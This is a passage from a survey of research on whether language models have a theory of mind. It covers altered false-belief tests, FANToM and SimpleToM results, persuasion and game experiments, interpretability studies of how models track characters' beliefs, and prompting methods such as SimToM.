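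The team tested six open models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral. Each model answered once directly and once with a chain of thought, in which it had to write down the character's belief after every sentence of the story. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six models, for the original stories and seven of the ten alterations.

| Alteration | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
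|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 89.6 |
| A known trickster gives misleading information | 36.1 | 61.1 |
| The story includes irrelevant details | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| The container is transparent | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| The character cannot interpret the label | 35.4 | 27.1 |
| The object is "on" the container, not "in" it | 32.9 | 24.2 |
| The object changes by itself | 55.7 | 43.6 |
| The character must infer the contents from someone's feelings | 37.6 | 25.5 |

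In one story of the last kind, Esther gets a gift box from her parents. She shakes it and can tell that it holds something small, like truffles or licorice. Her parents wrote on the card that they are sure she will like the present, and she has told them that chocolate truffles are the only sweets she enjoys. She should expect truffles, although the box contains licorice. Nickel and colleagues suggest that writing out each step can hurt performance when an early detail, such as Esther's remark to her parents or the fact that a character can't read, determines how to interpret everything later.

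The differences between individual alterations are less certain than they look in the table. Judging by the percentages, each model answered only about 8 to 14 questions of each kind, so a drop of 12 points is one or two questions per model. The overall drop is clearer. Without a chain of thought, Llama 3, the strongest of the six models, got every unaltered question right but only 62.5% of all questions.

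Nickel and colleagues also checked the written steps against lists of acceptable ones. When a model's steps were correct, its answer usually was too, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.58. The team concludes that the models mostly followed their own reasoning. But easy stories could produce both good steps and good answers, so the correlation can't show that the steps caused the answers.

All six models are now old, and the dataset has no human scores. The team left out models trained specifically to reason because it could not control the form of their chains of thought. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about those models.

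### Several questions about one fact

Researchers can also check a correct answer without changing the story, by asking other questions that depend on the same understanding. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, built a test this way from 256 conversations. In one of them, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. Each set of questions has six types:

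1. What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? The model answers freely.
2. The same question, with two answers to choose from.
3. Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? The model lists everyone.
4. Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? The model lists everyone.
5. Does David know the correct answer to the question about the breed? Yes or no, for each person.
6. Does Sally know that Linda has a golden retriever? Yes or no, for each person.

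Anyone who understands that Kailey missed that part of the conversation should be able to answer all six. The strictest score therefore gives credit only for a completely correct set. If a model is right 90% of the time on each of six questions, and its errors are independent, it will get all six right only

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53

or about 53% of the time. If its errors always fall in the same sets, because it either understands a conversation or misreads it entirely, it will get 90% of the sets right. The gap between the score on single questions and the score on whole sets therefore shows how far the answers depend on a shared understanding.

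Kim and colleagues call it "illusory theory of mind" when a model answers some of these questions correctly but fails others that require the same reasoning. The table gives the percentage of sets in which every answer was correct. The first column covers question types 3 and 5, the second covers types 4 and 6, and the last covers all the types used in the comparison with people, which left out the free answers.

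| | Who can answer the question | Who knows the fact | All types compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought, June 2023 | 40.2 | 57.7 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought, October 2023 | 31.4 | 41.1 | 14.8 |
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on other FANToM conversations | 55.9 | 54.4 | 53.7 |

People's three scores were nearly equal, while GPT-4 did much worse on complete sets than on either group of questions. GPT-4's scores also fell between June and October under the same version name, which illustrates why Hu and colleagues want researchers to use models that stay fixed.

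Flan-T5 XL, in the last row, is a much smaller model, but its three scores are almost equal, like people's. Training on questions of this form can evidently make a model's answers agree with one another, so agreement alone doesn't prove that a model understands who knows what. Disagreement is stronger evidence that it doesn't, although there are other explanations. For example, a list needs every name right, so one slip fails the whole set.

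The human score of 87.5% also calls for caution because it is based on just 32 sets, of which computer science students got 28 right. The students did not answer the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant after the lists, so they had fewer chances than the models to contradict themselves.

A 2026 rerun tested newer models on 174 of the question sets, with another language model grading the answers. GPT-5.5 got 67.4% of the sets entirely right, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. These scores are much higher than those from 2023 but still below the students' 87.5%. The comparison with the old scores is inexact because the grading changed, and contamination could account for some of the gain because FANToM had been public for more than two years.

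The newer models made two opposite kinds of mistakes. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 treated a man who arrived late as though he had heard a story told before he came in. Elsewhere, GPT-5.5 was too cautious and left a participant off a list because he had not explicitly shown that he knew something said in front of him.

Some apparent mistakes may be reasonable interpretations. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there when he described it. A model answered that he thinks she does know, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. A reader of the results objected that in cases like this the model may be keeping track of who people seem to be, while the official answers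 depend only on who heard what. The person who ran the test agreed that the two explanations compete, and suggested grading the reasoning as well as the answer. That would help show whether the model interpreted the scene differently or failed to follow it, if the written reasoning reflects how the model got its answer.

### Two stories with the same logic

Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about language models to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. The first requires only that a model give the answers people give, while the second also requires that it reach them by the same kind of computation. Those who credit models with a theory of mind mostly rely on matching answers, and those who deny it mostly use altered tests to argue that the computation is different, so both can be right. Hu and colleagues prefer the second standard, but they acknowledge that psychologists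 still disagree about which computation people use.

Ullman had used a similar distinction in 2023. He argued that we judge minds partly by how they produce their behavior, which is why people don't feel rude when they ignore a recorded "have a nice day". A test can therefore be valid for children and still leave doubt about a machine that passes. Ullman used this argument to reject both options in a choice Kosinski had posed, that models that pass the tests have a theory of mind or that the tests don't measure it in people.

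Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, looked for a standard that does not require a language model to think as people do. They define theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behavior. This causal model should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It should be abstract enough to work the same way in different situations. It should also be consistent, using the same principles to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions.

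They wrote two stories that share one structure:

| | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost choice | A box next to the character | A film starting in 5 minutes |
| High-cost choice | A basket about 50 steps away | A film starting in 90 minutes |
| What each may offer | Apples, oranges or both | Action, romance or both |
| What the character goes by | Beliefs about the fruit | Beliefs about the genres |

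If Jason likes apples, dislikes oranges, and believes that the box has only oranges and the basket has apples, he should cross the room. In another story, he likes romance, dislikes action, and believes only the later film is a romance, so he should wait. The team generated all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents for each story and recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to each choice.

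GPT-4o did reasonably well on coherence. In both stories, its predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of human judgment that accounts for beliefs, desires and costs. The test was fairly easy because that model picks the nearby box 85% of the time, but GPT-4o still agreed with it more than with a rule that always picks the box.

To test abstraction, the team compared GPT-4o's answers on matching cases from the two stories. Identical patterns would give a correlation of 1. GPT-4o's predictions of actions had a correlation of only 0.48. When the team gave it an action and asked about the character's mental state, the correlation was 0.78 for what the character believed and 0.18 for what the character wanted.

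The consistency test compared GPT-4o's answers within the same story. If GPT-4o infers certain beliefs and desires from Jason's walk to the basket, it should also predict that a character with those beliefs and desires will walk to the basket. Often it did not, and it fell short in both stories even under a lenient rule that accepted any inferred mental state that led back to the observed action.

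One objection to the abstraction result is that the stories may not be equivalent in practice. Someone might gladly walk 50 steps for an apple but refuse to wait an extra 85 minutes for a romance. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a rule-based model, not with people's answers to both stories. The consistency result is harder to dismiss because the costs are the same in both directions.

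It is unknown how far these findings apply to newer models. Muchovej and colleagues tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and they took its probabilities directly, without a chain of thought. They expect other models to fail too, because language models have difficulty recovering causal structure from statistical patterns, but they accept that later models could develop a theory of mind. The gains on FANToM are a reason not to assume that newer models share GPT-4o's inconsistency, though FANToM's questions are about who knows what and never require a model to infer a desire from an action.

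## Whether models act on the beliefs they can report

Most of the tests so far ask a model to state what a character knows or believes. Several research teams have tested whether a model that can correctly state such facts about a person also uses them to predict and judge that person's behavior or to choose its own moves.

### Three questions about a can of chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, asked three questions about each of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier.

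1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? No, because she can't see into the can.
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? She will pay.
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? Yes, because she didn't know about the mold.

The stories avoid words such as "see" and "notice", so the model has to infer that the can is opaque. Language models wrote the stories, and the team kept only those that all three human annotators accepted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models tested. Guessing would give 50%.

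| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o scored 15% on the third question, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it usually judged people as if they had known the hidden fact. GPT-5, from August 2025, did worse on the second and third questions than o1-preview, which is almost a year older, so the gap had not steadily narrowed with newer models. Human participants' accuracy fell much less from one question to the next, although that comparison used only 50 of the stories.

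The scores on the first question probably overstate the models' ability. Every story is about someone who doesn't know the key fact, so the right answer is always "no", and a model that assumed everyone was ignorant would score 100%. Control stories like Kosinski's would have caught this bias. A model might also misread the third question, taking "reasonable" to mean "a good idea, given the mold". But rewording the question did not help the three models the team tried it on, and none scored above 30%.

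Both models did better when the prompt included their own answer to the first question. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67% to 97% on predicting behavior and from 25% to 84% on judging it. GPT-4o rose to 83% on behavior but only to 42% on judgment. A general instruction to think step by step helped less. In one story, Emily's neighbor sees her carrying a toolbox in which she has hidden a venomous snake. GPT-4o's lengthy reasoning concluded that the neighbor would keep away because the snake was dangerous, but never addressed whether the neighbor knew about it.

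### Predicting a move and playing against it

The model is not a participant in these stories. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, wanted to know whether models adapt their own actions to other agents. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also calls the difference between the two the "knowing-doing gap".

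Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always plays the same move. The literal score is the percentage of the partner's moves that the model predicts correctly. The functional score is the model's average regret, or how much less it earned per round than the best possible player:

regret per round = (best possible total − model's total) / number of rounds

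A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner that always plays rock, the best player always plays paper and earns 1 point per round. A player that chooses all three moves equally often earns an average of (1 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 0 points per round, so its regret is 1 point per round. Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret each model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own prediction.

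| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 70B predicted almost all of its opponent's moves in rock, paper, scissors, but played about as well as a player choosing at random. Its accurate predictions may not be good evidence that it modeled its opponent, because next-word training rewards continuing a pattern, and after a long run of "rock" the most likely next word is "rock".

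DeepSeek-R1 did the opposite, playing almost perfectly but predicting badly, and Riemer and colleagues could not explain why. It did not play as well against a tit-for-tat style partner, whose moves depended on DeepSeek-R1's own. Its regret against that partner was 0.91 in the same game.

These are old, openly available models, and the result doesn't carry over to the best recent ones. In the study by Sohail and colleagues, GPT-5 earned more than people at rock-paper-scissors, against opponents harder to predict than these.

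### Choosing what to tell someone

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can work out what to reveal to change someone's choice. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, A, B and C. The persuader wants A and knows everything about all three. The target prefers C but lacks four pieces of information.

In one game about AI policy, a persuader tries to get a target to choose option A over options B and C. The persuader may withhold facts but can't lie. The target dislikes fast development and likes public trust. The persuader can win by revealing only that A will slow development and that C will speed it up. Revealing everything would fail, because the target would learn that B both slows development and increases trust, and would choose B.

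The target was a program that chose rationally, believed whatever the persuader told it, and described its knowledge and preferences only when asked. The persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences from the start in half of the games and had to ask about them in the rest.

| Persuader | Target's knowledge and preferences visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 124 people | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | Not reliably above 10% |

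The researchers generously estimated that revealing facts at random would succeed 10% of the time. o1-preview was far better than people at working out what to say when it was shown the information, but worse when it had to find the information first. People asked about everything they needed in roughly 40% of games, while no language model did so in more than 23%.

The human result is weak too. Some participants never persuaded the target in five attempts, while others nearly always did. Seeing the target's preferences did not help people either, which suggests that much of their difficulty was in selecting facts.

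Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the experiment with a newer model, o3. It again excelled when it could see the target's knowledge and preferences and performed at chance when it couldn't. Yet o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders when the targets were people, who respond to more than the relevant facts. The team concludes that o3 has learned which cues go with which behavior but lacks a causal understanding of how beliefs and desires produce choices. That may be right, but the experiment can't rule out the simpler possibility that o3 rarely asks questions because its training mostly rewarded answering them.

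### Producing a belief without talking

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne task. The model is told what a character should end up believing and has to arrange events that produce that belief. For example, to make Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box, the model can let her see it in the basket, send her out of the room, and then move it to the box. Harder tasks involve beliefs about beliefs, or up to three goals that the model must achieve together.

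Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people did 15 each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to outperform people. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two easy practice tasks, so the human average describes a selected group.

Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a finished story that achieved the same goal and passed only if it answered every question about the story correctly. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief and leaves out two older models that achieved almost none of the goals.

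| Model | Passed the questions | Achieved the goal | Passed only the questions | Achieved only the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 238 tasks | 16 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 222 tasks | 26 tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 172 tasks | 26 tasks |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 62 tasks | 74 tasks |

GPT-5 would look like the weakest of the four models if they were judged on the questions alone. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have made it easier for GPT-5 to act in the scene. Another possible reason is that a model acting in the scene can choose a simple sequence of events, but to answer the questions it has to follow a sequence that someone else chose.

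The models and the people all did better when the goal was a true belief. The models' success varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a military base, even though the underlying tasks were the same, which is a reason to doubt that the models have one general skill. The tasks are also much simpler than real situations, because the characters always go where the model sends them and nobody has a reason to resist.

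### Ask, tell or pass

In Ackerman's *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), the model is itself a player and, like the other characters, may not know where objects are. The model and a teammate compete against two opponents. Characters enter and leave a room and move objects between containers, and then the game master announces who will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that person's team a point. Before the answer, the model may ask someone what is in a container, tell someone what is in one, or pass. Asking or telling carries a half-point penalty, and passing carries none.

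The right move depends on who has to answer and who knows what. If the teammate has to answer but missed the last change, the player should tell her. If she already knows, the player should pass. If the player has to answer but left the room while others stayed, the intended move is to ask the teammate.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people recruited from online AI alignment groups. The people did well on every task. Without written reasoning, the best recent models matched people at judging what others knew, but no model did notably better than chance at recognizing its own ignorance. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at judging what others knew, and some also matched people at judging their own knowledge.

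Much of the benefit of reasoning came from avoiding unnecessary actions. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning paid to tell its teammate that the bag contained an orange. With reasoning, it noticed that the teammate had seen the orange go in, so it passed. Reasoning also made models more likely to lie to opponents, which the rules allow, although the newest models lied less than their predecessors.

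Two further experiments used some of the more successful models without reasoning. In one, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. In the other, the models read the usual stories but answered direct questions about the players' knowledge instead of choosing a move. The table gives the average percentages of correct responses for seven models when acting and six when answering questions.

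| What the model must work out | Acting on the story | Acting on the list | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the player itself knows | 53 | 92 | 62 |
| Whether the teammate knows | 89 | 98 | 95 |
| Whether the teammate's belief is true or false | 64 | 97 | 99.7 (asked what she believes, in false-belief stories) |

The contrast between self and others is less sharp here than in Ackerman's summary. On the last task, GPT-5.2 scored 98% when acting on the story, but the other six models scored 53% to 63%, so most models also had trouble with someone else's belief.

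The scoring of the self-knowledge task is also debatable. Suppose the player saw an apple go into the box and then left. Asking guarantees a net half point if the teammate answers truthfully. Passing earns a full point if the apple is still there, so passing is the better choice if the player thinks the apple probably hasn't moved. A model that passes may therefore be taking a sensible risk. Risk-taking can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models also did poorly when asked directly, with no points at stake, whether they knew *for certain* what was in the container.

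### Why a right answer may not lead to the right action

A model might fail to act on a belief because it never worked it out. That could explain the self-knowledge results, where models often answered even direct questions incorrectly, and the persuasion game, where they often failed to ask for the information they needed. It doesn't explain the results from the stories about Mary or from the games in which models could say what their teammate believed.

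In those cases the model seems able to work out the belief but doesn't use it unless something in the prompt leads it to. Gu and colleagues raised scores by repeating the model's own answer back to it, which added no new facts about the story. Ackerman's list did supply the answers, but it didn't change the rules or payoffs, so trouble with the rules can't explain those models' earlier failures.

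Training may also have taught models habits that conflict with the task. Without reasoning, Ackerman's models tended to tell people things those people already knew, as one might expect of systems trained to be helpful. Choosing rock, paper and scissors equally often is the textbook strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but it works poorly against one who never changes. This explanation is plausible but largely untested, because none of these studies retrained a model to see whether the habit went away.

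Some failures have little to do with theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to play and asked it to maximize its reward, but its regret was still 0.15. Its regret fell to 0.10 when they removed the payoff table from the prompt, so the table itself seems to have made the task harder. Similarly, Ackerman gave models a list of who knew what, but six of the seven weakest did not consistently improve, apparently because they could not use the list to choose a good move.

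### What actions show, and what questions show

Asking "Is Mary aware of the mold?" signals to the model that Mary's awareness matters. An action test, such as a game, can show whether the model realizes this unprompted. The persuasion game also showed whether models seek information they lack, which only an interactive test can do.

But acting successfully is weak evidence that a model reasons about beliefs. The simple learning program in the rock-paper-scissors test had one of the lowest regrets, though it only kept a table of past moves and rewards. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define functional theory of mind by how well an agent adapts, whether or not it represents anyone's mental state. Adapting well may be enough for a user who wants a helpful assistant, but it is not enough for predicting what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation, where old patterns may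 no longer work.

Direct questions are better than a model's moves for locating a failure. From their moves alone, the models Ackerman tested seemed to have similar trouble with their own knowledge and with their teammate's true and false beliefs. When asked directly, they could nearly always say what the teammate believed but often could not say whether they themselves knew. But a correct answer doesn't show whether the model had tracked the teammate's belief all along or worked it out only when asked.

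## How a model keeps track of a character's beliefs internally

To find out when and how a model works out a character's belief, researchers have read and changed its activations while it processes a story.

### Probes for two points of view

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories from BigToM, a published collection of belief tests. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement to each story, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and labeled it twice, once for whether it was true and once for whether Noor would think so.

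Researchers trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could tell whether a statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at telling whether a character believed the statement, but those on one group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

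Mistral answered only 33% of two-option false-belief questions correctly. Its activations contained information about the character's view, but the model mostly failed to use it.

Zhu and colleagues then tried steering the model. Random directions and the direction for "the character believes this" had almost no effect. The most effective direction was the one for false statements that the character believes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

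| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 → 85 | 33 → 66 | 31 → 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 → 63 | 47 → 74 | 37 → 38 |

With steering, Mistral got both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story right almost twice as often, so steering did more than make it attribute false beliefs to everyone. DeepSeek-7B did not improve on that measure because it did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. The models tested by Kouwenhoven and colleagues showed the same pattern when a passage used the word "thinks".

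According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found in 2024 that models' representations of other people's beliefs change with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording shouldn't matter. Representations of the facts are fairly stable. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones represent beliefs more reliably.

### Bob, Carla and the order markers

Probes can find a belief without explaining how the model arrived at it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps that lead to the belief, mainly in the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

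In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt explains that characters have beliefs only about what they did or saw, and that the model should answer "unknown" otherwise. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers propose that the model finds the answer in four steps:

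1. It gives each character, container and drink a marker for its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second (layers 20–34).
2. It copies the markers for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", which also has its own marker as the second drink. This binds the three together (layers 33–38).
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their markers to the last token before the answer. There it looks for a drink with matching markers and retrieves that drink's own marker, "second drink" (which the last token holds in layers 34–52).
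4. It uses "second drink" to find the word with that marker, and retrieves "coffee" (layers 52–56).

Steps 3 and 4 are both examples of what the team calls a lookback. A lookback works like a cloakroom ticket, where one half stays on the coat and the guest keeps the other. In the model, one copy of a marker stays with the stored information and another goes to the place that will need it. Attention matches them. An attention head computes a list of numbers *q*, the query, for the current token and another list *k*, the key, for each earlier token. It then weights each earlier token by

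weight ∝ exp(*q* · *k* / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the lists. Matching markers make *q* · *k* large, so the head draws mostly on the token with the matching marker.

The team suggests that training favors this arrangement because a model processes the story before it receives the question, so it can label the information once instead of preparing an answer to every possible question. On this account, the model links Carla, the cup and the coffee as it processes the story, but computes the answer only after the question appears.

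### Copying a value from one story into another

To test this hypothesis, the researchers copied activations between two runs of the model and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. The test of step 4 went like this:

1. Run the original story and ask what Carla believes the cup contains. The model answers "coffee".
2. Run a second story in which Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with some other new drink. The same question now gets the answer "tea".
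3. Save the activations at the last token of the second run, at one layer.
4. Run the original story again, but put the saved activations in the same place.
5. Check the answer.

If the model still answers "coffee" after activations from the second story are copied into its run on the original, the copied activations contained nothing that affects the answer. If it answers "tea", they already contained the word itself. The hypothesis predicts that copying at earlier layers will make the model answer "beer". Tea was the first drink in the second story, so the activations should contain the marker "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

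The team did this with 80 pairs of stories at every layer. Copying at layers 34 to 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", and copying after layer 56 changed it to "tea" in all 80 pairs. The answer "beer" is strong evidence for the markers because it is the wrong answer to the original story and doesn't appear in the second story.

To test the binding in step 2, the researchers used a second story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with those at the same words in the reversed story. This changed only the information about order, but the answer switched from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably at layers 33 to 38.

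The hypothesis also predicts that changing the markers at the characters and containers should not affect the answer if the matching markers at the drinks change too. The researchers replaced the markers at the characters and containers with those from a story in the opposite order. When they held the activations at the drinks fixed, the answer switched to the other drink. When they let those activations update as well, the answer mostly stayed the same.

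### Whether Bob could see Carla

Some of the stories also state that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his. Bob should then believe that the cup contains coffee, whereas without this information the right answer about his belief is "unknown". The order markers can't supply "coffee" on their own, because the model has bound the coffee to Carla, not Bob.

Prakash and colleagues found evidence of a separate visibility marker, which the model creates at the sentence about who can see whom. They ran the model on stories in which one character could not see the other, copied in activations from versions in which the first character could, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink.

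| Where they copied activations | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentence only | 10–23 |
| The question and answer words only | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onward |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two changes worked only when made together. A lookback would produce this result, because replacing only one copy of a marker leaves a pair that doesn't match. Further experiments suggest that the model uses the visibility marker to retrieve the order marker of the character being watched, but stories with only two characters can't settle what it retrieves.

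### How far the mechanism extends

The dataset combines 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. Memorized phrases alone also wouldn't explain why copying an activation changes the model's answer from "coffee" to "beer" at some layers and to "tea" at later ones. The experiments are good evidence that the model uses a systematic procedure for these stories.

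Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results in the same experiments. But the researchers chose these models because they did well on the task, and they analyzed only stories that the models answered correctly. Most smaller models did much worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 35% of the time when the story did not mention who could see whom, and 9% of the time when it did. The mechanism may therefore explain how some models succeed, but not what the others do.

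With a third character added, all three models could still handle characters who knew only about their own actions, but none consistently gave the right answer when some characters could see others.

The team found preliminary signs of the same steps when Llama-3-70B answered BigToM questions, at roughly the same layers. But the markers lay along different directions in the model's activations, so a detector built on the restaurant stories might miss them in other text. Open conversation differs even more from those stories, because people rarely say who can see whom and nobody supplies rules for when a belief forms. These experiments can't show whether a chatbot uses lookbacks to follow what its user believes.

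### Searching for the parameters and layers responsible

Other researchers have tried to find the parts of a model that theory of mind depends on. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for individual parameters. They estimated how much a small change to each parameter would hurt the model's answers to false-belief stories, using

sensitivity = average of *g*² over the stories

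where *g* is how quickly the model's error changes as the parameter changes. They took the most sensitive parameters, excluded those that were also important for predicting ordinary text, and set the rest to the average value of the others in the same part of the model. This changed at most 0.005% of the parameters. On Kosinski's stories, including the controls, Llama-3-8B's average score fell from 62% to 49% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 67% to 43%. Changing random parameters had no such effect.

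Disturbing these parameters also made models worse at copying out a passage of text and lowered most models' scores on a general knowledge test, so it would be a mistake to call them "theory-of-mind parameters". Wu and colleagues link the parameters to the way most of these models encode word positions. Damage to that encoding could hurt any task that depends on who did what and in what order. The reported drops are also worst cases, because the team tried many amounts of disturbance and reported the most harmful one for each model. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score barely changed, and its score on false beliefs about mislabeled containers rose from 19% to 55%.

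In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) looked for the layers that contain information about mental states. One copy of a model read a dialogue in which two people bargain over food, water and firewood. A second copy received the first copy's activations from a single layer and answered questions about what each negotiator wanted, believed and intended. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the second copy correctly identified the first negotiator's desires 41% of the time when given activations from layer 2, but only 2% of the time with layer 24. They conclude that information about mental states is mainly in the early layers.

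A simpler explanation is that the second copy makes the inference itself. It is a complete language model, and activations in early layers are still close to the original words, so it may be reading the dialogue from them. It scored 37% even from layer 0, close to the baseline of 40%. Simple probes also did best in the early layers, but they might be picking up on words such as "firewood". Comparing these results with those of a classifier that sees only the wording would help, as it would for probes of a user's own attributes.

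Li, Shi and Deng next trained the early layers to produce activations from which the second copy could answer correctly. They call this steering, but they trained small sets of added parameters rather than adding a fixed direction to the activations. They had the second copy write the next line of a negotiation from the improved activations. People rated 100 such responses from 0 to 1 on how well they took the other person's mental state into account. The average for Llama-3 rose from 0.17 to 0.49. It reached only 0.31 when the researchers also trained every layer of the second copy. Training the early layers evidently helps, but this doesn't show that a model without this training works out people's beliefs in those layers.

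### Belief tracking or general bookkeeping

The restaurant stories test ignorance but contain no false beliefs. Bob and Carla each fill a different container, and nobody changes the contents afterward, so "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" A model could answer both by keeping track of who is linked to what.

Models also keep track of the states of inanimate objects. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes experiments in which Belinda Li and colleagues used probes to read the states of objects in a text, such as whether a beaker was full or empty. When they edited the model's representation of a beaker, the model then described actions that fitted the beaker's new state.

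In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested whether models store beliefs separately from facts. They gave three 7-billion-parameter models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models then completed a sentence about either what Anna thinks or what is true. By copying activations between texts, the researchers found a component that held the color. Changing it affected answers about belief and reality roughly equally, so it isn't specific to beliefs.

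A different component, active when the model processed the question, determined whether it answered with the color Anna believed it was or the real one. Copying that component's activity from another text could switch the answer between blue and red without carrying over the other text's color. This is better evidence that models distinguish a belief from a fact, although Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same arrangement also handles fiction, hypothetical situations and other times. Tracking beliefs may be one of several uses of a general system for tracking what is true in each context.

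A general system could still support theory of mind, since people also need ordinary memory to follow the story of Sally and Anne. But theory of mind includes predicting what someone will do from their beliefs and desires together, and none of the questions about Anna's cup require that.

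## Prompting and training methods that raise theory-of-mind scores

When a language model gets a false-belief question wrong, it often answers with the facts of the story instead of what the character believes. Researchers have tried to correct this by changing the prompt, adding a program that tracks beliefs, and training the model further. All three methods can raise scores considerably, but it is less clear whether they make a model better at reasoning about people or only at handling one kind of story.

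### Hiding what the character did not see

The simplest method, SimToM, changes only the prompt. Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, based it on simulation theory, the idea that people understand others by imagining themselves in their position. One of their stories takes place in a coffee shop:

1. A woman fills a cup with steamed whole milk.
2. A man replaces it with oat milk without her seeing.
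3. She adds cinnamon, and a customer gets the drink.

In one story, a woman serves a cinnamon latte without knowing that its whole milk was swapped for oat milk. A model that reads the whole story and is asked which latte she thinks she served will often answer oat milk with cinnamon. SimToM first asks the model only which events the woman knows about, and the model should leave out the swap. A second prompt gives it the remaining events and asks the question. Oat milk no longer appears in the text, so whole milk with cinnamon is the obvious answer.

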